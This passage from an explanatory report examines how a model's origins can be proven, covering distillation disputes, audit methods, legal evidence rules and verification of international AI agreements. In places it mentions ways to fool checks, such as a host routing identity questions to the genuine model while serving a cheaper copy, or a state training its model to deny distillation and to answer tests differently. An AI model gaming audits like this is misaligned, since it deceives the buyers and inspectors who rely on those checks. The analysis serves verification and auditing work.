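K3's "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" is far weaker evidence than Composer 2's identifier, though the two look similar. K3 generated its string one token at a time, based on what its training had made likely. Composer 2's identifier came from the software that ran the model, where someone at the company had typed it in. If Composer 2 had been built on a different model, the company would have had little reason to use that label. The label was in effect a statement by people who knew the answer, though they hadn't meant to make it public.

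Cursor soon confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. One of Cursor's founders said it was a mistake not to name the base in the announcement. Moonshot said Cursor was authorized to use the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI. The dispute was therefore about disclosure, and it ended quickly because Cursor knew the facts and confirmed them.

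The share of computing power doesn't affect the origin claim, because a model that begins as K2.5 derives from K2.5's weights however long its new developer trains it. Outsiders would have struggled to prove Composer 2's origin by comparing weights, because Cursor hadn't published the model's weights.

The case also shows that a model's statement about its identity can implicate the wrong company. Kimi K2.5 often says it is Claude, and a model built on it may do the same. If Composer 2 said "I am Claude", someone who didn't know it was built on Kimi K2.5 might accuse Cursor of distilling Claude, when the behavior came from the base model.

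### Solar Open and GLM

Upstage, a South Korean company, built Solar Open 100B for a government program to develop national models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, alleged that Upstage had derived the model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The allegation rested on the model's published weights, and its self-reports again played no real part.

The comparison measured the cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small group of weights that scale the numbers passing through each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Matching layers of the two models averaged about 0.99. Different layers within one model were much less similar, so 0.99 looked like proof of copying.

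LayerNorm weights, however, usually start at 1 and stay positive. If two independent lists have the same average *μ* and the same standard deviation *σ*, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + (*σ*/*μ*)²)

When the standard deviation is one tenth of the average, two unrelated lists have a similarity score of 0.99. The similarity comes from their shared average, and subtracting that average before comparing the lists removes it. Shuffling one list also exposes the problem, because the score stays near 0.99 even though the numbers no longer line up.

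The accuser's control, which compared layers at different depths, was a poor one because those layers have different functions and their weights can differ even within one model. A better control is the same layer in an unrelated model. When other engineers tried this with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, they also got high values. The score of 0.99 was therefore about as likely whether the accusation was true or false.

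Upstage answered with statistics and, at a public session on 2 January, with training logs and intermediate checkpoints. An untrained model predicts tokens no better than chance, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. A run that began from GLM's weights would normally start much lower. A dishonest company could fake a graph of the loss, but a consistent series of checkpoints that others can test would be much harder to fake.

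The accuser apologized the following day. The dispute ended quickly because the weights were public and Upstage had kept its records. The logs resolve the claim that Upstage started from GLM's weights, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the training data included any of GLM's outputs. Checking that would require examining the data itself.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The White House had made the general accusation in an April memo, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The new advisory was more specific about which models each company had targeted. The table compares the allegations, as The Next Web summarized them in *US intelligence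 advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, with Anthropic's counts.

| Company | What the agencies allege | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
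| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and attacking Claude Code | 13 million by February 2026 |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | None reported |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |

The allegation against Moonshot is the broad one, covering Claude and GPT over more than a year. If the agencies are right, Kimi models had at least two teachers, and K3's answers on 17 July named one of them, so a reader relying only on those answers would miss at least one other. Greenblatt had independently found that K3's hidden reasoning read more like that of OpenAI's models than Claude's.

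The evidence in the advisory, as reported, mainly describes how the companies got access to the models. They allegedly used fraudulent accounts, went through resellers known as transfer stations, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. A provider can use these details to check its own traffic, but readers without access to traffic logs can't use them to verify the attribution to a particular company.

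The advisory and Anthropic's reports also can't be counted as independent evidence, because Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, and the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the agencies had intercepted the traffic themselves or obtained documents from inside the companies. They may have done so, but the published allegations don't rely on such evidence.

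In their boldest claim, which goes beyond access, the agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop. Millions of exchanges show that a company wanted the answers, but not how much those answers improved its models. Showing that would take a comparison of models trained with and without them. The agencies were more cautious about the government's role, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of saying that Beijing directed them.

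The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This could produce better evidence in future if a provider chose the alterations at random and recorded them beforehand. The alterations would then work like the canaries an author plants in a book, and could link a later model to answers sent to particular accounts. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. An alteration meant only as a marker could be harmless, such as a choice between two equally good phrasings, but one meant to spoil the training data would harm these customers.

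Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China would probably have denied the allegations whether or not they were true, so the denial is weak evidence either way. A company that could rebut the allegations could show its training records, as Upstage did, but it might also stay silent to protect legitimate trade secrets.

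## What each method can support in an audit or in court

An auditor or litigant who can plan ahead has more kinds of evidence to choose from than the parties to these disputes had. The right choice depends on whether they need a lead, corroboration or a finding. A lead is a reason to investigate further. Corroboration strengthens a conclusion that other evidence already supports. A finding is a conclusion that an auditor could sign based on one method alone.

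| Evidence | Claim it can support | Access needed | Known error rate | How easily the audited party can change the result | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model has learned to link itself with a name | Queries | Unknown for distillation; about 60% of models in one sweep gave a wrong name at least once | Very easily, with a system prompt or a few hundred training examples | Lead |
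| Trained self-report (adapter) | Fine-tuning added a behavior of a kind the adapter has learned to report | Weights of the model and its base | Unknown for teachers; for one implanted behavior, 16% false reports against 33% true ones | Probably by training against the adapter, though nobody has tested this | Lead |
| Weight test | Two models' weights have a common source | Both sets of weights | The auditor sets it for the exact test; none evident in 141 unrelated pairs for the robust one | Easily for the exact test, with difficulty for the robust one | Finding |
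| Likelihood test | The model learned from text like the teacher's | Token probabilities from the model and an earlier checkpoint | 0 or 5 false accusations in 19 trials, depending on how the auditor set the threshold | Easily, by training on another teacher's answers | Corroboration |
| Stylometry | The model writes like the teacher or its relatives | Text | None in 59 trials, which shared three teachers | Easily, with about 200 answers from another teacher | Corroboration |
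| Dataset test | The model trained on the text or a copy of it | Usually token probabilities, plus canaries or matched unpublished text | At most *k*/*N* with canaries; false positives can be almost certain with badly matched text | Fairly easily, by paraphrasing or removing duplicates | Finding with canaries, otherwise a lead |
| Account logs | Accounts linked to a company collected the teacher's answers | The teacher's provider | Unknown | By using resellers or buying transcripts | Finding about collection, corroboration about training |
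| Developer records | Any origin claim | The developer's consent or a legal order | Unknown; developers sometimes don't know all their upstream models | By withholding or editing them; a series of checkpoints is hard to fake | Finding, if others can check the records |

The error rates come from different experiments, mostly on small models whose developers weren't hiding anything, so they don't allow a precise ranking of the methods. For four of the eight kinds of evidence, nobody has published the error rate needed to support an accusation.

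### From a lead to a finding

Take a model with public weights that calls itself Claude in a tenth of its answers. That is reason enough to investigate, and the investigation could go as follows:

1. Write down the origin claim and the most plausible innocent explanation. Here the claim might be that the developer collected Claude's answers and trained on them, and the rival that it used someone else's public dataset.
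2. Run the weights on a separate machine, so that neither a hidden system prompt nor a forwarded question can supply the name.
3. Compare the weights with those of published models, in case the model inherited the name from one of them.
4. Run a likelihood or style test, with the candidates, controls and threshold fixed in advance.
5. Ask the developer for the fine-tuning data, the contracts or download records that show where it came from, and the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

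Only the fifth step can distinguish the claim from the rival explanation, because the same answers leave the same traces in a model however the developer got them. If the developer refuses to share its records, the auditor should report that the model probably learned from text like Claude's and that nobody outside the company knows how the developer got that text.

An auditor can also work out when more testing is pointless. Raising a probability from 20 to 95 percent requires a combined likelihood ratio of 76, and raising it from 50 to 95 percent requires 19. If every remaining test has a likelihood ratio below 2, or would respond to the same feature as a test already run, the auditor should stop and report the probability reached. The report should list every test, including those that found nothing.

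### Whether a host serves the model it advertises

Buyers of AI services have the narrower question of whether a host is running the model they paid for. A host that sells access to an expensive model can save money by running a smaller one or a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely, and the buyer sees only the answers.

Asking the model fails here for reasons mostly unrelated to distillation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open models and their quantized copies to identify themselves, 500 times each. The answers gave only the family and the maker, which are the same for the original and the copy. Questions about size or quantization succeeded in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. A host can also put a false name in the system prompt, or recognize a question like "What model are you?" and send it to the genuine model.

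Reading the answers for style doesn't help much either. The classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell a model from its quantized copy were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers are right about 98 percent of the time when the models are unrelated.

A better approach compares many answers from the host with many from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the characters match, and then calculate

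distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the host's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If the host's answers and the trusted answers come from the same model, they resemble each other about as much as the trusted answers resemble one another, so the distance between the two sets is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the auditor repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits them at random and measures the distance again. This lets the auditor set the false positive rate in advance, much as shuffling hidden units does when comparing weights.

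In simulations, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and it flagged 11. One host's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers didn't share the results with the company before publication.)

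A flag means that the answers differ, and a host can cause that without changing the model. Cai and colleagues note that the distance can be large even for a reputable provider serving the right weights, because hosts run different software. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its own audit flags such harmless differences:

| What the host changed | Audits that flagged it |
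|---|---|
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, very different temperature | 30% |
| Same model, temperature of zero | 60% |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

If the only innocent explanation for a flag is a slightly different temperature, the flag has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favor of substitution. If the host may have changed the reasoning effort, the ratio is about 1.3. The flag therefore gives a buyer's complaint almost no support unless the buyer first establishes which reasoning effort the host used.

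Audits have become very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colors, and compare how often it makes each choice with a trusted endpoint's record. An audit takes 250 requests over five questions and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. They convert each question's p-value *p* to tan[(0.5 − *p*)π] and combine the converted values, so one strong result can outweigh several weak ones. With equal weights, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 give a combined p-value of about 0.005. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models. But changed settings also triggered it for some models, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result doesn't show whether the host substituted the model or made some other change, such as adding a hidden prompt or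 a search tool.

Passing the equality test is weaker evidence than being flagged by it. Cai and colleagues found that when a host sends only a fifth of requests to a quantized copy, the test detects the substitution about as rarely as it raises a false alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers and warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller provides the model it advertises, since the test covers only the prompts tried. Buyers can make evasion harder by drawing prompts from their own ordinary work and spreading them over weeks.

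To confirm a flagged result, the buyer usually needs the host's cooperation. Token probabilities are more sensitive than text, but many hosts don't return them, and the buyer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues consider hardware the most robust solution. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove which program and weights it is running. When Cai and colleagues tested this with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3 percent. The proof would show that a host runs a particular file of weights, but someone would still have to establish how the developer made it.

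### Combining a name, a style and account logs

Several weak items can add up to a strong case, but only if each adds something that the others don't. Suppose the provider of model T accuses another developer of collecting T's answers and training model M on them. M calls itself T, M writes like T, and the provider's logs show heavy use of T by accounts that it links to the developer. The prior probability is 20 percent, and all the rates here are invented:

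- M's style matches T's in 60 percent of cases in which the accusation is true and in 15 percent of cases in which it is false.
- A model with T's style calls itself T in 50 percent of cases, and a model without it in 10 percent. Both rates are the same whether or not the accusation is true.
- The provider's logs point to the developer in 70 percent of true cases and 7 percent of false ones. In the false cases, analysts have misattributed the accounts, or the developer collected the answers only to compare products.
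- The logs are independent of M's style and name, once we know whether the accusation is true.

The style match has a likelihood ratio of 60/15, or 4. To get the ratio for the name by itself, we add up the two ways in which M could come to call itself T:

if true: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34

if false: 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.16

That is a ratio of about 2.1. Multiplying it by the style's ratio of 4, to get 8.5, would count the same evidence twice, because under these assumptions how often M calls itself T depends only on its style. The probability of seeing both the style and the name is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 if the accusation is true and 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075 if it is false. The ratio of these is still 4, so the name adds no evidence once the investigator knows about the style.

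| Evidence counted | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 4 | 50% |
| Style and name, wrongly multiplied | 8.5 | 68% |
| Style and name, combined correctly | 4 | 50% |
| Style, name and logs, all wrongly multiplied | 85 | 96% |
| Style, name and logs, combined correctly | 40 | 91% |

The gap between 91 and 96 percent may look harmless, but it halves the chance of accusing an innocent company.

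The transfer experiment is the reason to expect this dependence, but the dependence may be only partial. If T's answers included introductions such as "I'm T", a model trained on them might use the name 60 percent of the time, against 40 percent for a model that had picked up T's style some other way. The name would then add a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and style and name together would give a probability of 60 percent.

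The account logs, by contrast, come from the provider's servers and don't depend on anything M writes, but an investigator could still count the same evidence twice. If the 20 percent prior already reflects a government accusation that relied on these logs, the investigator has to set a new prior that excludes the accusation. And if analysts linked ambiguous accounts to the developer partly because its model had called itself T, the logs and the name are not independent evidence.

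Suppose the developer admits that M learned from T's answers but says it got the answers from a public dataset. M's style and name are then about equally likely whether or not the dataset claim is true, so only the logs help distinguish the two explanations. With the logs' likelihood ratio of 10, the probability is 71 percent, however closely M resembles T.

### Records that European regulators can demand

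The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

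In the template, the developer lists the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed and user data, and the web domains from which it collected the most text. The developer also states whether it generated synthetic data for training, including by distillation, and which models on the market it used to do so. A truthful summary could therefore identify the chatbot's teacher model, which many people try to learn by asking the chatbot.

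A newspaper that found its domain on the list would have far better evidence than anything the model could write about its training. The domain's absence would prove little, because large developers have to list only the top tenth of domains by volume, and the developer may have obtained a copy of the newspaper's archive from another source. The summary also isn't detailed enough to identify individual articles or books.

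The Act lets the Commission, through its AI Office, seek evidence beyond the summary. It can demand a developer's technical documentation, which must cover where the training data came from, and evaluate the model itself, through an API or with further access. A developer that withholds information or gives false answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

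Rights holders can't use these powers themselves, and under the Act's preamble, the AI Office is not supposed to check training data for copyright compliance work by work. Someone who suspects that a summary is false can complain to the AI Office, and a well-documented test result would give the office good reason to request the records. Otherwise, the person would have to sue to get them.

### Machine output under US evidence rules

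The hearsay rule generally doesn't stop a US court from admitting a model's statement such as "I am Claude". Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and the Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to those rules, also gives the practical reason that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

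*Machine Testimony* (2017), an article by the law professor Andrea Roth, opens with *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, a 2015 appeal about whether a program's output was hearsay. The defendant said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico. An agent had entered the coordinates of the arrest into Google Earth, which put a labeled tack on the map, north of the border. The court held that the tack wasn't hearsay, because the program had placed and labeled it automatically. A tack placed and labeled by a person would have been hearsay.

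Kimi's "I am Claude" resembles the automatic tack because a program generated it. Another reason it isn't hearsay is that critics quote it as a trace of training, not as a true statement. The writers who sued OpenAI, by contrast, quoted ChatGPT's statements about its training data because they wanted the court to believe them. The identifier that revealed Composer 2's origin resembles the tack placed by hand, since an engineer typed it. It would probably still be admissible against Cursor, because the hearsay rules exempt statements that a party's employees make about their work.

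Machine output isn't reliable just because the hearsay rule doesn't apply to it. Roth argues that courts force machine output into categories made for other things, treating it as hearsay, a physical object or a method behind an expert's opinion, and that none of these gives juries enough help in judging whether to believe the machine. Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, extends this criticism to every source whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. The other side can check a chatbot in a way it can't check a human witness, by asking it the same question a thousand times, provided that the same version is still running.

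The party offering the output must first authenticate it, with enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a self-report, the party must show that this model produced these words on this date, and a complete record of the calls should be enough. A qualified person can often certify a computer record without coming to court. The committee stresses that this threshold is much lower than the one for reliability. An authentic transcript of "I am Claude" proves that the model produced the sentence but doesn't show what caused it to do so.

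Explaining the cause takes an expert, and Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The party has to show that its expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993, federal judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. A comparison of weights does well by these standards. An expert who inferred distillation from a name alone would struggle to meet them, because the error rate of that inference is unknown. A style test falls in between, and the opposing party would ask whether researchers had validated it on models like the one in the case.

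If a party presents AI output without an expert, Rule 702's standards for expert testimony may not apply. Proposed Rule 707 would apply them to such output. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and took comments until February 2026. Critics feared that the rule would make routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage harder to use, or force poorer litigants to hire costly experts.

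In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to reopen it for comment yet. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machines. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system.

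The rule was not in force in late 2026 and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version would need more than three years to take effect. The committee met again on 15 October. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts that opened the meeting but reports no decision on Rule 707. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. For now, a party that offers a self-report without an expert has to satisfy the existing rules on relevance, authentication and unfair prejudice.

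### Enough to sue and enough to win

A plaintiff needs much less evidence to start a case than to win it. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Twombly* and *Iqbal*, a complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, and the judge assumes at this stage that those facts are true. A model's self-report can help make the claim plausible, especially alongside a style match or a detailed account of who collected what. A complaint that quotes only a chatbot is risky, because the judge may find an innocent explanation just as likely.

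If the complaint survives, the plaintiff can seek discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material. Requests must be proportionate to the needs of the case, and test results help by narrowing them. A court is more likely to order a developer to produce the data from one round of fine-tuning than all of its training data. The most useful items are lists of datasets with their sources, contracts with data vendors, training logs and checkpoints.

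At trial, a civil plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Courts don't calculate likelihood ratios, but the invented case illustrates how this standard differs from the one for discovery. The style and the name together made the accusation 50 percent likely, which might be enough to obtain discovery but is not enough to win. The account logs raised the probability to 91 percent.

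The evidence a plaintiff needs also depends on the legal claim. A provider suing over fraudulent accounts may need to show only that the defendant opened them and collected answers in breach of the terms, and the provider's logs can support that directly. The provider needs evidence of training only if its claim or damages depend on what the defendant did with the answers. An author suing over copyright has to connect the developer to a copy of a particular book.

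Discovery may also fail when the records are abroad or have been deleted. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations there to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval, so a foreign court's order to a Chinese developer can conflict with Chinese law. If a company deletes training logs that it had a duty to keep, a US federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavorable to the company, but only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. As soon as a lawsuit looks likely, a plaintiff should therefore demand in writing that the developer preserve its logs and checkpoints.

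## What each method can support in verifying an international agreement

A court can penalize a company that withholds its training records, but it has little power over a foreign government that does the same. If rival states agree to limit how they build AI models, each needs its own way to check that the other complies. An agreement might require a state to show that a model:

- came from the training run that the state declared;
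- took no more computation than the agreement allows;
- did not learn from prohibited data, such as code for breaking into computers;
- was not built from another state's weights or outputs.

No agreement in force verifies any of these, and the United States and China have not come close to one. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). China's account of the September talks was that the two countries can continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). None of these reported outcomes commits either country to prove how it trained a model.

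### When the audited party is a state

A state can control the model, the computers that run it and the records of how it was made, and it may have years to prepare for an inspection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats such a state as a "covert adversary", which wants to break the rules but does so only if it can still appear to comply.

A favorable self-report from a state's model is almost no evidence of compliance, because a government that trained a model on a rival's outputs can also train it to deny this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 percent of compliant models and 98 percent of violating ones deny such training. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 in favor of compliance.

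Verifiers may also be questioning the wrong model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that tests of public products can't reveal models that a state uses only in secret. A dishonest state might also recognize the test and answer it differently.

States can have honest reasons to resist inspection, because the best evidence about a model's origins is its weights, data and code, which are also its developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit compares verification to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. Treating a state's refusal that way is fair only if the inspectors can offer a method that protects those secrets.

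### An unfavorable statement as grounds for inspection

A model's statement that it was copied from another model is less reliable than a person's admission, even if it seems more credible than a denial because no government would choose to embarrass itself this way. People trust admissions because the speaker knows the facts and has no reason to invent them. A model usually has no information about which model was its teacher, and the statement may be a common error that its developer overlooked.

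An embarrassing statement could still be a lead, but allowing an inspection for every such statement could produce mostly false alarms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes challenge inspections based on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which one member can demand an inspection of a site in another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states have declared 200 models and that 10 of them break a rule against copying. If statements naming a foreign model come from half of the violators and a fifth of the others, they come from 43 models, 38 of which follow the rule. If each of the 43 led to an inspection, almost nine in ten inspections would be at the wrong place.

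A rival could also plant the statement. It could publish a dataset of its own model's answers and wait for the other state's developers to collect it. In the transfer experiment, a thousand ordinary answers were enough to change a model's name. The rival could also run a different model under the suspect's label, as the host of the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint did, and save the transcript. The suspected state could plant false statements too, to waste inspectors' time or make them stop taking such statements seriously.

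Using a statement as a pretext takes even less effort. Most models in the August sweep gave a wrong name at least once, so a government that wants to inspect a rival's laboratory can probably get a statement to cite as a reason by asking the rival's model often enough.

Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings in steps: a request for clarification, focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the state's AI computers, with partial penalties as another option. A self-report could reasonably justify the request for clarification, provided that an independent body can reproduce it on the declared weights, using a fixed list of questions and putting the same questions to reference models. An inspection should require evidence that doesn't depend on the model's words, such as account logs or a whistleblower's testimony.

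This caution gives a state that really is cheating more time at every step. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause the most advanced AI development. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier where development paused, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, the two sides can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9.

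### Proving what a model was trained on

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a method that doesn't rely on the model's statements about its training. The developer gives inspectors a training transcript, which consists of the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. The inspectors then test whether that data produced the model's weights. A procedure that can establish this is called a proof of training data.

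The developer has to prepare before training begins:

1. It computes a hash of every text in the dataset. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the text changes.
2. It combines all the hashes, plus a random number of its choice, into a single seed.
3. It uses the seed to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, and to choose some texts to hold out.
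4. It trains the model in that order and saves regular checkpoints.

Afterward, the inspectors work through the transcript:

1. They recompute the seed from the declared data and check that the starting weights match it.
2. For each interval between checkpoints, they sample about 1 percent of the texts and measure the model's loss on them before and after.
3. They check that the model remembers those texts unusually well right after the interval in which it supposedly trained on them.
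4. They look for abrupt jumps in the weights, or in the loss on the held-out texts.
5. They rerun the training for every suspicious interval and a few random ones, and check that the result is close to the reported checkpoint. It won't be identical, because hardware introduces small random differences.

The seed prevents a developer from taking a finished model and constructing a false dataset, or choosing convenient starting weights, that would lead to the same model. This works because changing a single text changes both the starting weights and the order of all the data.

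The third check relies on the fact that models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. For any text,

memorization = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

If the declared order is false, about half of the sampled texts should show a larger rise in memorization than the median training text. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of that happening by chance is about 0.00004.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The checks detected transcripts that joined two separate training runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed data the model was not trained on. The memorization check missed undeclared code equal to 5 percent of one interval's data, but the added code produced a visible jump in the weights, and rerunning the interval confirmed the discrepancy. The new checks required about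 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting the reruns.

These results come from small models and from forgeries that the researchers devised themselves. The researchers describe the method as an opening proposal and have not proved that it resists other forgeries. It can miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few intervals, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. Both gaps are serious for claims about distillation, because a developer can distill a model with little data and then train it further by reinforcement learning.

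### Connecting the transcript to the chips

A genuine training transcript for one model doesn't show that the state trained no others. Shavit's proposal addresses this by having the chips keep records. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a hash of that copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips from an international register, check them for tampering, and demand a training transcript that accounts for each hash.

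The number of inspections needed depends on how much of the state's hardware a forbidden run would occupy. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips and a run needs about 4,000 of them for a year, or 4 percent. A randomly chosen chip has a 96 percent chance of not having been used in the run. The chance that none of 60 such chips was used is 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9 percent, so 60 inspections a year would catch the run about nine times out of ten. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which would occupy only about 10 chips for a year, would take roughly 24,000 inspections a year for the same odds.

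Shavit estimated that around 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programs, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the inspectors needed.

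Much of this system is still only a design. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat them, so Shavit relies on inspectors to find signs of damage. Shavit also left open how to prove that a transcript is genuine. Choi and colleagues later developed checks that address this problem but don't fully solve it.

### Combining several kinds of verification

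The IAEA checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete, and Baker and colleagues apply the same two criteria to AI. A declaration is incorrect if it includes a forged transcript and incomplete if it omits a secret data center. No test of the declared models would reveal the missing data center.

Baker and colleagues' scheme has six largely independent layers, each meant to answer both questions. One uses security features in the chips. Two use outside devices, one to tap the data that passes between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The technical layers need a great deal of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until that research succeeds.

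The layers that rely on people could start sooner. They can also provide testimony from someone who knows the facts, which a model's self-report usually can't. For example, an engineer who helped collect a rival's outputs remembers doing it. How well these layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. A state can study satellite images or customs records without the other side's permission. Inspections of data centers and developers, including audits of training transcripts, require access, and chip tracking requires rules about how companies build the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology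 that doesn't exist yet. If that is right, an agreement could start before the technology is ready, but with more intrusive inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements. Six include challenge inspections, four some form of proof of training, and three rerunning declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power to train. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller centers.

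Small-scale training is a particular problem for rules about a model's origins. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They say it could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily all of it. Fine-tuning on a rival model's answers can easily fit within the remaining 10 percent.

### Where tests of weights, outputs and datasets fit

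Tests of the model itself could run in what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. In the version described by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply and guard the machines, so they can believe the results. The inspected state controls what leaves the building, so it can limit the output to a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". The state first gives the inspectors only hashes of its files. It later brings the files into the cluster, where software checks them against the hashes and runs the agreed tests.

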